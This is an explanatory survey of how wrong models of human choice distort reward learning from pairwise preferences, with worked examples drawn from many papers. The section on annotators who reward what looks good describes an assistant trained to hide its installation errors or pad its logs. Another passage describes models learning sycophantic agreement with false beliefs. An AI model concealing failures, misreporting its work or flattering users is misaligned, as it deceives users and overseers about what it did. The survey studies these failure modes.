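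The researchers tested noise by changing how the simulated annotator chose. In separate tests, the annotator followed the Bradley–Terry model, gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, gave less weight to the earlier part of each movement, or skipped pairs in which both movements were poor. Noise made the robots' behaviour much worse even though test accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

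These results are only indirect evidence about wrong models of choice. The fit assumes Bradley–Terry noise, so the damage from that noise must have come from limited data and poor generalisation. Of the four changes, only the lower weight on earlier moments alters which of two movements the annotator tends to prefer. The experiments show that a search for high scores can expose errors that tests on held-out pairs miss, whatever their cause.

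### Regret and summed reward

Someone who compares two clips of a robot may judge the quality of its decisions as well as what happened in the clip. The usual method adds up the rewards within each clip and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the totals. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose using regret instead, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. When each action has a certain outcome,

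regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

V is the total reward the robot could still collect from a given position by acting as well as possible. The log-odds of choosing clip A over clip B equal B's regret minus A's regret.

Suppose a van starts five steps from its destination and loses 1 point for every step until it arrives. In one clip it takes two steps towards the destination, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the usual method predicts that people choose each clip half the time. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that people choose the first clip 98% of the time.

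The two models can also favour opposite clips. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a wall but the clip ends before the crash, while another car avoids a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because the scrape is penalised, but most people would probably prefer the second. To fit that choice, a model based on summed reward has to assign a higher reward to the scrape than to speeding towards the wall, which reverses the true order of the immediate rewards.

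Knox and colleagues tested the regret and summed-reward models with 50 people who compared short clips of a van on a simulated 10-by-10 grid. Participants had learned the van's rewards as sums of money, such as $50 for reaching the destination and −$50 for hitting a sheep, so the researchers knew the true reward. Over 1,812 choices, the average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to choose the clip that improved the van's position more.

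The wrong model of choice led to worse driving mainly when data were scarce. With about 18 to 90 choices, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both always did, although the regret model still had a slightly higher average in nearly every test. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons only to help the summed-reward model. Without them, that model produced worse driving than moving the van at random.

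If people choose by regret, the wrong model can still succeed because it can give each action a score equal to minus its regret plus some constant, so the best action in each position still has the highest score there. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the mistake of treating advantage, which is regret with the sign reversed, as reward.

Adding a constant to every step's reward matters when a task can end early. Under the summed-reward model, adding 2 to the van's reward of −1 per step doesn't change the predicted choices between clips of equal length. But it turns the penalty into a bonus of +1, so the van scores highest by driving around forever instead of reaching its destination. In tasks that could end early, Knox and colleagues found that the summed-reward model performed catastrophically unless they corrected for this.

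### Mistakes about what the person could have chosen

Reward estimates can also go wrong when a developer is wrong about which options a person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who notices only an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger pack will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

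A wrong model of choice can lead a system to infer the exact reverse of a person's true preference. Suppose a person dislikes mud, with a reward of −1 for each muddy square they cross. They know of two routes, with three and four muddy squares, and take the one with three. A robot wrongly assumes that they chose from routes with one, two and three muddy squares. It gives equal prior probability to two possible rewards for each muddy square, −1 and +1.

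If the probability of taking a route is proportional to e^(reward), someone who dislikes mud would pick the muddiest of the robot's three routes 9% of the time, and someone who likes mud 67% of the time. The robot therefore assigns an 88% probability to the person liking mud. If it had used the two real alternatives, it would have assigned a 73% probability to the person disliking mud.

Freedman and colleagues produced such reversals in simulated grids containing lava. The worst losses occurred when the best route was on the robot's list of options but not the person's, and the person considered some routes missing from the robot's list. The robot's mistake then reduced true reward by 2.06 points on average and 24.7 at most. No other type of mistake reduced it by more than 0.23 on average. The median loss was zero for every type, because the robot often arrived at equally good behaviour.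 Some mistakes increased true reward, typically when the robot's list included all the person's options plus some worse ones.

This risk is smaller in pairwise labelling, because developers know which two answers were on the screen. It grows again if annotators read only one of the answers, or if developers infer comparisons from clicks without knowing which options people noticed.

### When annotators reward what looks good

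Annotators may know which options they are comparing but see only part of what happened in each. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log the annotator reads. They assume that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model but compare the values they expect the options to have, given what they saw.

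Suppose that the annotator takes an empty log to mean a 10% chance of a hidden failure, worth −2, and a 90% chance that the assistant never tried, worth 0:

| What happened | True value | What the log contains | Value the annotator expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation worked | 4 | Success message | 4 |
| Installation failed, error shown | −1 | Error message | −1 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | −2 | Nothing | −0.2 |

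The annotator chooses the hidden failure over the visible one 69% of the time, although the hidden failure is worse. If installations work half the time, an assistant that hides errors appears to be worth 1.9 on average, and one that shows them appears to be worth 1.5. The true values are 1 and 1.5, so training on these choices teaches the assistant to hide its errors. An annotator who thought a hidden failure more likely than not would have ranked the two failures correctly.

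Lang and colleagues proved a general version of this result for cases where the same events always look the same to the annotator. Suppose that training finds behaviour that looks best but is not best. Compared with the truly best behaviour, annotators must then either overestimate it more, which the paper calls deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which it calls overjustification. The proof uses the identity

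apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

Compared with the best behaviour, the learned behaviour has a higher apparent value but a lower true value, so people must overestimate its value more or underestimate it less. An assistant shows overjustification, for example, when it fills the log with unwanted detail to prove that it did the work.

Even a developer who knows exactly what annotators saw and believed may be unable to recover their true values. For example, a successful installation looks the same to annotators whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the developer cannot learn from their choices how much they mind that setting. In three of four small simulations, a fit that used the annotator's actual beliefs led to the best behaviour.

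Leaving information out of the reward model can do as much harm. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the feeding robot's reward model, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A robot with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time when it was trained on the true reward.

### How much a small error in the choice model matters

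No model of human choice is exactly right, so developers need to know how quickly the reward estimate gets worse as the model becomes less accurate. Most of the theory concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from what people do rather than from their pairwise choices.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that an arbitrarily small error in the model of human choice can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. If actions can vary continuously, a person's behaviour can be almost identical to the model's in every situation, yet the squared error in the reward can be more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, which barely affects behaviour overall, but the likelihood depends only on those actions. Hong and colleagues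 think the model's errors are unlikely to coincide with the data this way in practice.

They also proved a more reassuring result. Suppose that the log-probability of every action, as a function of the reward's parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some constant c. Then

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between actual and assumed behaviour

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure D used earlier. The condition rules out, for example, someone who becomes less likely to choose vanilla as the reward for chocolate rises, then more likely as it rises further. In simulated tasks with short-sighted or misinformed people, smaller errors in the model of behaviour went with smaller errors in the inferred reward. The same happened with a model based on ten people playing a lunar-landing game.

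When the errors in a learned reward are small, only options that are far enough apart are sure to stay in the right order. If the squared errors in two scores add up to 0.02, the gap between the scores can be wrong by at most 0.2, so the order is correct whenever the true gap is larger than that. In the example with options a, b and c, the average divergence between people's choice rates and the Bradley–Terry predictions from the true utilities is only 0.045. But the squared errors in the fitted scores add up to 1.25, and the fit reverses the order of a and b.

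Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified exactly which errors in the choice model do not change the important conclusions when data are unlimited. They studied the Boltzmann model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two actions by making each action's probability proportional to e^(β × value).

| What the developer wants to learn | What must be true of the person |
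|---|---|
| The best action in every situation | They choose the best action more often than any other |
| The order of all possible ways of behaving | They follow the Boltzmann model, though possibly with a different β |

For example, suppose three actions are worth 3, 2 and 1, and a person chooses them 50%, 20% and 30% of the time. The model ranks the best action first but reverses the other two, which matters when the best one is unavailable. The guarantee about the best action also holds only when people choose from all the actions at once, not from separate pairs. In the a, b, c example, people choose the better option in every pair more than half the time, but the fit still wrongly ranks *a* first.

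Skalse and Abate also proved that none of the standard models is guaranteed to identify the best actions if the developer is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts future rewards. Hong and colleagues found that, under their condition, a small mistake of this kind causes only a small error in the reward. The results are compatible because Skalse and Abate require the best actions to be exactly right for every possible reward, whereas Hong and colleagues measure an average distance. In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate also measured distance and still concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

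*Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and found that a robot inferred their rewards far less accurately when it wrongly assumed Boltzmann choice than when it knew their biases. One short-sighted simulated person walked to a small reward nearby because they could not see a larger one further away. A robot that assumed Boltzmann choice inferred that the small reward must be nearly as good as the large one.

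### Evidence from language models

No published test appears to show that comparison context caused an inversion in a deployed AI system. The closest evidence comes from research models, a company's account of its own products and a public leaderboard.

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory of sycophancy on a range of models and datasets. For a noticeable share of prompts, the average learned reward was higher for agreeing with a false belief than for correcting it, and the direction of this gap predicted whether optimisation would make agreement more common. However, the gap alone does not show whether comparison context caused it.

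They also cite a 2025 report in which OpenAI attributed unwanted changes in a deployed model's behaviour to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. But as Shapira and colleagues say of such evidence generally, it does not separate the effect of a biased reward from the effect of the training method.

On the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, direct votes between related chatbots were more one-sided than their scores implied. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the scores for this effect, no two versions or sizes of the same model changed order.

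Reward models might have a similar problem, because developers often train them on pairs of answers from a single language model. Bakshi and colleagues tested for this in people's choices between summaries. When both summaries came from the same model, the log-odds of the choices were about 1.17 times as large as the scores implied, but the effect was not clear in the training portion of the data alone. If two options are each compared with a common standard, a difference in noise of this size could reverse their order only if the better option's lead over the standard was less than 17% larger than the other option's lead.

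## Remedies that model how people choose

Developers can try to prevent inversions by replacing the Bradley–Terry formula with one that allows for the comparison context. If pairs differ in difficulty, the obvious replacement gives every pair its own noise scale, but this is too flexible to help. In the earlier example, people choose a over c 88% of the time and b over c 73% of the time (log-odds of 2 and 1). Both of these explanations fit exactly:

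| a's lead over c | Noise scale for a and c | b's lead over c | Noise scale for b and c | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | b |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | a |

Choices determine only the ratio of each reward gap to its noise, so if the noise scale can take any value for any pair, the choices are compatible with either order. A usable model has to restrict how the noise varies, for example by giving each annotator one noise scale for all their choices.

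### Noise scales for annotators

Yamagata et al., in *Relatively Rational* (2024), and Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate the utilities together with a rationality parameter β for each annotator. The formula is

P(annotator i chooses x over y) = σ( β(i) × (u(x) − u(y)) )

Multiplying every utility by 10 and dividing every β by 10 leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the choices determine only the ratios between annotators' β values. These ratios are enough to correct some inversions. Suppose the 88% above comes from specialists and the 73% from hurried crowd workers. If the crowd workers also compare a with c and choose a 66% of the time, their log-odds for that pair are 0.67, a third of the specialists' 2, so their β is a third as large. In the specialists' units, b's lead over c is 3 and a's is 2, so b is better.

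This correction requires some overlap between the annotators' comparisons. If the specialists see only a and c and the crowd workers see only b and c, the ratio of their β values remains unknown. The method also does not help when the same annotators compare both pairs and one pair is harder, because each annotator has only one β.

Shejole and colleagues let β range from −1 to 1. A value of 1 describes someone who follows the Bradley–Terry model, 0 someone who answers at random, and −1 an adversary who tends to pick the worse option. In their experiments on real and simulated data, the method did better than several alternatives and worked well with random and adversarial annotators. Yamagata et al. tested a system that learned from people's advice about its actions, and also report better results than when they assumed that everyone was equally rational.

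Both methods assume that all annotators share the same utilities. In the earlier example, 60% of people valued a above b by 3 and 40% valued b above a by 6, so b was better on average. A model with negative β values can fit these choices by scoring a above b by 6 and giving a's supporters a β of 0.5 and b's supporters a β of −1, which treats b's supporters as adversaries. Reversing the scores and the sign of every β fits equally well. To choose between the two rankings, the developer has to make an assumption about the annotators, such as that most of them are trying to pick the better option.

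Crowd-BT, a 2013 model that Shejole and colleagues use for comparison, describes carelessness differently. An annotator with a reliability of 0.9 follows the true utilities 90% of the time and the reversed utilities the other 10%. This annotator picks the worse option about 10% of the time even when the gap in utility is very large, whereas errors under the β formula become very rare as the gap grows.

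### Noise scales for prompts

Some prompts (the questions or instructions that a chatbot answers) are unclear or need specialist knowledge, which makes all the answers to them harder to compare. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore give each prompt its own noise scale s:

P(x over y) = σ( (u(x) − u(y)) / s(prompt) )

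If every answer had its own score, this scale could not change the order of the answers to a prompt, because it would divide all the gaps between their scores by the same number. But it can change the order when a reward model computes scores from features and gives each feature the same weight for every prompt. Suppose a point of accuracy is worth 2 and a point of clarity is worth 1. Annotators compare answers about tax that differ only in accuracy, with a noise scale of 3, and answers about cooking that differ only in clarity, with a noise scale of 1. A Bradley–Terry fit gives accuracy a weight of 0.67 and clarity a weight of 1. When one answer to a new prompt is a point more accurate and the other is a point clearer, the fitted model wrongly scores the clearer one higher.

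The choices in this example cannot reveal the noise scales, since accuracy could really be worth 0.67. Khorasani and colleagues add information by using labels that record how strongly annotators preferred an answer. They convert each label into a margin, with larger margins for stronger preferences, and train the language model on the quantity

g = (gap between the answers − margin) / s

They proved when known values of g and the margins determine s. Suppose x is better than y, y is better than z and x is better than z, each with a margin of 1. The gap between x and z is the sum of the other two gaps, so

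g(x,z) − g(x,y) − g(y,z) = 1/s

which fixes s. If the margin between x and z were 2, the left side would be 0 whatever s was. In general, the scale is identifiable unless one can give each answer a number so that the differences between these numbers equal all the margins. A single pair of answers is therefore never enough.

The labels do not reveal g, and most prompts in the training data had only one pair of answers, so Khorasani and colleagues trained a small network to predict the scale from the prompt. They do not claim that its output equals the true noise. Their best version also uses margins and corrects for the length of answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, it beat ordinary direct preference optimization in 68% and 65% of comparisons on two sets of prompts, as judged by a separate reward model. Because of the margins and length correction, these results do not isolate the effect of the noise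 scale.

### Discounting choices that look biased

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each annotation. A language model estimates the probability D that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then

β = σ( k × (θ − D) )

In the main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. A choice with D = 0.2 therefore had a β of 0.998 and a choice with D = 0.6 had a β of 0.002, so the method came close to deleting choices that looked biased.

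The researchers tested it on questions that psychologists and others designed to provoke known biases. One famous question of this kind describes Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and asks which is more probable: that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and a feminist. Most people choose the second, although it cannot be more probable than the first. No people labelled the training data. The researchers simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, trained a reward model on their choices and then trained a language model, Mistral 7B, on its scores:

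| Training | Unbiased answers on 2,900 test questions |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 42.4% |
| β = 1 for every choice | 1.8% |
| β set for each choice | 67.6% |

When β depends on which answer the annotator chose, the fit can rank the minority's answer higher. At equal scores, the pull towards the biased answer is proportional to 0.75 times the β of biased choices, and the pull towards the unbiased answer to 0.25 times the β of unbiased choices. The fit therefore ranks the unbiased answer higher if the β of unbiased choices is more than three times that of biased choices. If β depended only on the question, it would be the same for both choices, and the biased answer would always rank higher. In a smaller experiment with 205 questions, a version that ignored the annotator's choice gave 9.4% unbiased answers, compared with 54.6% for one that used only the chosen answer.

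The correction thus depends on the language model's classification of which answer is more biased. In the larger experiment, this was correct for 82% of pairs, after the researchers had used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the model's classifications for biases it usually got wrong. For the 21 biases it identified correctly more than 85% of the time, the share of unbiased answers rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four it identified correctly less than 55% of the time, the share rose by at most 1 point.

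These questions had correct answers, but for matters of taste the same method could replace the annotators' preferences with those of the language model. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but argue that reinterpreting choices is justified where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally.

### Feature weights that depend on the options

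Bower and Balzano correct for people's tendency to compare options only on the features that differ most. In their model,

log-odds of x over y = sum of w(k) × (x(k) − y(k)) over the features k that stand out in this pair

The developer estimates the weights w from the choices and ranks the options by their weighted totals on all the features. This recovers the true order in the earlier example with a = (3, 0, 0), b = (0, 2, 2) and c = (1, 2.5, 0). People compared a and b only on the first feature, where the options differ by 3. The log-odds of choosing a over b are also 3, so the feature's weight is 1. The same calculation for the other two pairs gives weights of 1 for the second and third features. Option b therefore has the highest total, although the Bradley–Terry fit put it last.

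Bower and Balzano tested the salient-feature model on 5,150 choices about which of two legislative districts was more compact. They compared the resulting rankings with seven sets of rankings people had made of longer lists of districts, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. The model did better than a Bradley–Terry model with the same features on six of the seven sets. In the largest improvement, its tau was 0.42 compared with 0.06. It did worse on the seventh set (0.14 compared with 0.20), and it had no advantage in predicting which of two shoes people would call sportier or more comfortable.

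Twenty pairs of districts appeared in both the direct comparisons and the longer ranked lists. For 4 of them, most people chose one district in the direct comparison but ranked the other higher in the list. Bower and Balzano treated the ranking as correct. They also used some of the rankings to decide how many features people attend to in a direct comparison, so the method did not learn the correction from the pairwise choices alone.

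Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, instead let every feature's weight vary smoothly with the options shown. In their linear context logit,

weights = θ + A × (average features of the options shown)

The vector θ contains the basic weights, and each entry of the matrix A gives the effect of one feature's average on another feature's weight. In their example, a diner cares more about wine and less about fast service when the restaurants on offer are expensive:

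| Restaurant | Price | Speed | Wine | Total with basic weights (−1, 1, 1) | Total with weights for an expensive pair (−1, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak Deluxe | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Château Caviar | 1 | −3 | 2 | −2 | 3 |

The diner chooses Château Caviar over Steak Deluxe 88% of the time, although Steak Deluxe scores 2 higher under the basic weights. If the data also include the example's two cheap restaurants and every pair appears equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks Château Caviar above Steak Deluxe. The linear context logit can recover the basic weights, but with three features it has 12 parameters, and estimating them requires choices between at least 12 different pairs.

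It is not obvious that the basic weights are the true ones, since the diner may really care more about wine on an expensive evening. In pairwise data, a context effect can also look exactly like a stable preference. With a single feature, the model's log-odds are

(θ + A(x + y)/2) × (x − y) = (θx + Ax²/2) − (θy + Ay²/2)

The right side is a Bradley–Terry model with the fixed utility θx + Ax²/2. Suppose θ is 1, A is −1, and two pieces of sushi have oiliness levels of 3 and 1. People then choose the less oily piece 88% of the time. The majority is wrong if the context changes people's weights, because their basic preference is for the oilier piece, but it is right if they like a little oil but not a lot.

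Tomlinson and Benson found that people who were offered oilier sushi were more averse to oil, and that people chose more expensive hotels when the hotels they saw had more stars. They describe these findings as correlations. People who already want a luxury hotel may be more likely to see highly rated ones.

### A model of noisy perception

De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (2024), build on Howes and colleagues' explanation of context effects, in which people have stable preferences but only noisy information about the options. In this model, a person makes two kinds of noisy observation:

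- an impression of each option's utility, which equals the true utility plus normally distributed noise
- a judgment, for each feature, of which option has more of it or whether they are about equal, which is occasionally random

The person combines these observations and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. If three features matter equally and each varies between options with a standard deviation of 1, being ahead on one is worth 1.13 on average. When b is ahead of a on two features and behind on one, someone who relied only on the second kind of observation would expect b to be better by 1.13, even if a's single advantage were large enough to make a the better option. This mistake is the opposite of the one in the salient-feature model, where one large advantage counts for too much.

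Exact calculations with this model are too slow, because they must average over everything the person might have observed. De Peuter and colleagues replace them with a surrogate for the cognitive model, made of two neural networks trained on simulated choices. One estimates the expected utility of each option from the observations, and the other uses these estimates to predict how often a person would choose each option. A combined version also lets the feature weights vary as in the linear context logit.

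They compared how well the models predicted held-out human choices. In the table, lower numbers mean better predictions:

| Data | Options per choice | Bradley–Terry | Salient features | Linear context logit | Surrogate | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 3 | 573 | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Legislative districts | 2 | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars | 6 | 7,414 | 7,416 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
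| Rental properties | 3 | 103,669 | 103,711 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The numbers are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better. The combined model did best or equal best on every dataset except cars, where the linear context logit did better. De Peuter and colleagues suggest that they had too few sets of cars to train the networks well. On the districts dataset, the only one with pairwise choices, the combined model lowered the average loss per choice from 0.638 to 0.610, compared with 0.693 for guessing.

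### Better predictions with a worse ranking

A model that predicts choices well can still recover the wrong utilities. De Peuter and colleagues also checked whether the utilities estimated from the district choices matched six sets of rankings that people had made separately. The table gives the average Kendall's tau:

| Model | Without added constraints | With added constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.16 | |
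| Salient features | 0.22 | |
| Linear context logit | −0.36 | 0.29 |
| Surrogate | −0.17 | 0.62 |
| Combined | −0.04 | 0.53 |

Without constraints, the three models that predicted choices best ordered more pairs of districts wrongly than correctly. The linear context logit had a tau of −0.36, so it ordered about 68% of pairs opposite to people's rankings. The researchers think this happened because participants had different ideas of compactness, and the flexible models fit this disagreement as if it were a context effect.

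The constraints discouraged the models from doing so. For the linear context logit, they penalised large context effects. For the surrogate, they kept the noise in people's impressions of utility near a high value, so that noise would account for the disagreement. With the constraints, the surrogate's ranking agreed with people's on about 81% of pairs. However, the researchers chose the constraints using one of the six sets of rankings they then tested the models on. The result shows that the surrogate can recover a good order when someone already has some evidence of that order.

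They also tested whether the surrogate could recommend designs for car frames and drainage networks after asking a simulated designer about a few dozen sets of options. Recommendations improved quickly, often within ten questions. But the simulated designers made their choices according to the surrogate itself, so the test does not show how well it would work if people choose differently. To apply the model to chatbot answers, developers would need to describe each answer by a list of features, and they would still be ignoring how people read and interpret the text.

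### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning does not try to explain why choices vary. It replaces each option's single score with a range of possible utilities, to reflect hidden context such as disagreement between annotators. In one version, each option has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and

P(a over b) = Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(τ(a)² + τ(b)²) )

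where Φ is the share of a standard normal curve below the given value. This is Thurstone's full equation without the correlation. Another version divides the utility scale into levels and estimates the probability that an option falls in each one.

The version with levels can reproduce the choice rates in the earlier example where the Borda count and average utility disagreed:

| Option | Utility | Average | Worst 5% of cases |
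|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for 40% | 6 | 0 |
| b | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 1 |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2 | 2 |

The spread shows that a is divisive, which a single score would not show. But the choices still don't determine the averages. If a's supporters valued it at 4 instead of 10, they would choose the same way, but a's average would be 2.4, below b's. The order of a and b by average utility therefore depends on the values the developer assigns to the levels.

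A developer can use the spread to train a cautious system that judges each answer by a low percentile of its possible utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that this made reward models trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels less likely to prefer harmful answers. In the table, such a system would choose c, which nobody strongly dislikes but which has the lowest average.

### Context as an input

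If developers know what affected a choice, such as whether an annotator was told to judge helpfulness or harmlessness, they can give that information to the reward model. The model can then learn a separate score for each, but someone still has to decide which score, or what mixture of the two, the trained system should maximise.

For influences that should not count at all, the developer can include them during training and ignore them when ranking the options. In a 2019 model called FactorBT, which Shejole and colleagues describe, an annotator sometimes judges the options and sometimes follows an irrelevant cue such as position on the screen:

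P(x over y) = w × σ(u(x) − u(y)) + (1 − w) × σ(effect of the cue)

Suppose b's reward is higher than a's by 1. Annotators choose by reward 60% of the time (w = 0.6) and otherwise follow a position cue, which leads them to pick the option on the left 90% of the time. Overall, they choose b 80% of the time when it is on the left but only 48% when it is on the right. If the software always showed b on the right, a Bradley–Terry fit would rank a first. FactorBT can separate the effects of reward and position if the position varies.

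Separating bias from quality is harder when everyone shares the bias. Shejole and colleagues describe another model, from 2024, that adds a bonus to the perceived score of options from a particular group. The bonus can differ between evaluators. If every evaluator gives the group a bonus of 1, the choices are the same as if all its members were better by 1 and there were no bias. The developer can therefore identify only the differences between evaluators' biases, unless they assume, for example, that the average bias is zero.

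### Other noise distributions

Some reward models drop the assumption that the noise is logistic. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) covers a broad class of noise distributions, including the normal, the Gumbel and the uniform. Each option's utility receives an independent disturbance from the same distribution, with density f and cumulative distribution F. If x is better than y by t, then

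P(x over y) = ∫ F(v + t) f(v) dv

The integral averages, over all disturbances v that x might receive, the chance that y's disturbance is not large enough to put it ahead. When t is positive, this probability is at least

½ + ½ × min( 2/3, t/√(6V) )

where V is the variance of the disturbance. With Gumbel noise, for example, a gap of 1 guarantees a choice rate of at least 66%, and the actual rate is 73%. The bound holds whatever the exact shape of the noise, but it requires the same noise for every option, so it does not cover pairs that differ in difficulty.

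### Why behaviour alone cannot identify mistakes

Each of these models needs an assumption about which parts of people's behaviour are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observed behaviour can determine which assumption is right. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour p(R), and for every possible reward function, some planner would produce that same behaviour.

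Suppose a person always chooses b over a. At least three explanations fit:

- They value b more and choose the better option.
- They value a more and choose the worse option.
- They value both equally and follow a fixed habit of choosing b.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that this does not help here. A program for the second explanation only has to reverse the reward function and the planner of the first, so the two are almost equally simple. In more complicated cases, the simplest explanation may even be the wrong one. A realistic account of a person has to include, for instance, why irrelevant numbers affect what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A program that lists what the person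 does and assumes that they want exactly that is shorter.

The result applies when the planner could be anything. A developer who assumes that the noise is symmetric and has the same distribution for every pair excludes most planners, and the choices then determine the order. But if the assumption is wrong, the choices may not show it, as with the two explanations for the sushi choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the necessary assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a rational choice. They see some hope of solving the problem, because people routinely judge when someone else has made a mistake, and they often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions, which a developer could try to identify. But these judgments vary between cultures and with the order of questions. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle involving gambles. The respondents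 disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after reading an argument for the other side.

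## Remedies that change what is asked and recorded

Developers can also keep the Bradley–Terry formula and collect more informative data by recording how long each choice takes, asking how strong a preference is, or changing which pairs people compare. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument covers all behaviour, so interpreting this extra information also requires assumptions, such as that people choose faster when one option is much better.

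### Why a faster choice suggests a larger gap

Psychologists often explain response times with the drift-diffusion model, which describes a choice between x and y in four steps:

1. The person starts with no evidence for either option, so their running total is 0.
2. The total drifts at a rate of v, the utility of x minus the utility of y, and also fluctuates at random.
3. The person chooses x when the total reaches a threshold b, or y when it reaches −b.
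4. The response time is how long the total takes to reach one of the thresholds.

A more cautious person has a higher b. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the resulting formulas:

probability of choosing x = σ(2bv)

average response time = b × tanh(bv) / v

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, and the average time is b² when v is 0. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a noise scale of 1/(2b). With b = 1, the two formulas give these values:

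| Gap (v) | Share choosing the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

When the gap doubles from 2 to 4, the choice rate rises by less than two percentage points, but the average time falls by almost half. Response times therefore help distinguish between strong preferences that have almost the same choice rates.

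### A condition that allows for skewed noise

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues proved a condition under which choices and times together show that x is at least as good as y, whatever the shape of the noise. Let p be the share of choices that favour x, F(x,t) the share of those choices that people make within time t, and F(y,t) the same for y. The condition is

p × F(x,t) ≥ (1 − p) × F(y,t) for every t

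In other words, whatever deadline one picks, people have chosen x at least as often as y by then. The proof assumes only that people choose faster when the difference they feel at that moment is larger, and that this relationship is the same for both options. Each deadline then corresponds to some size of lead, m, and the average lead of x over y is

∫ [P(x leads by more than m) − P(y leads by more than m)] dm

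with m running from 0 upwards. The condition makes the bracket zero or positive for every m, so the average cannot favour y.

In the soup and stew example, a person prefers soup by 1 on three days out of five and stew by 4 on the other two. Suppose each choice takes 4 seconds divided by the size of the preference, so soup choices take 4 seconds and stew choices take 1. By a deadline of 2 seconds, the person has chosen only stew, but over all days they choose soup more often. The condition holds for neither option, so it supports no conclusion, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit would wrongly rank soup first.

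Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also proved that the condition always holds for the better option if the noise is symmetric or people follow the drift-diffusion model. So with enough data, a developer who relies on the condition loses nothing when the usual assumptions are true.

### Ordering options through a common standard

If the noise is symmetric, response times can also order two options that people have compared only with a third. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani describe the method in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*. For each option that usually beats the third, the method is to find the time by which half of all trials between the two have ended in a choice of that option. Because the noise is symmetric, the lead that a person feels the option has over the third is larger than its true lead in exactly half of those trials, and these produce the faster choices. The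 time is therefore how long a choice takes when the felt lead equals the true one, and the option with the shorter time has the larger true lead.

Recording response times can correct the inversion in the example where people compare a and b only with c. The true leads over c are 1 for a and 1.5 for b. If a choice takes 3 seconds divided by the felt lead, the times are 3 seconds for a and 2 seconds for b, so b correctly ranks first even though its comparison with c is noisier.

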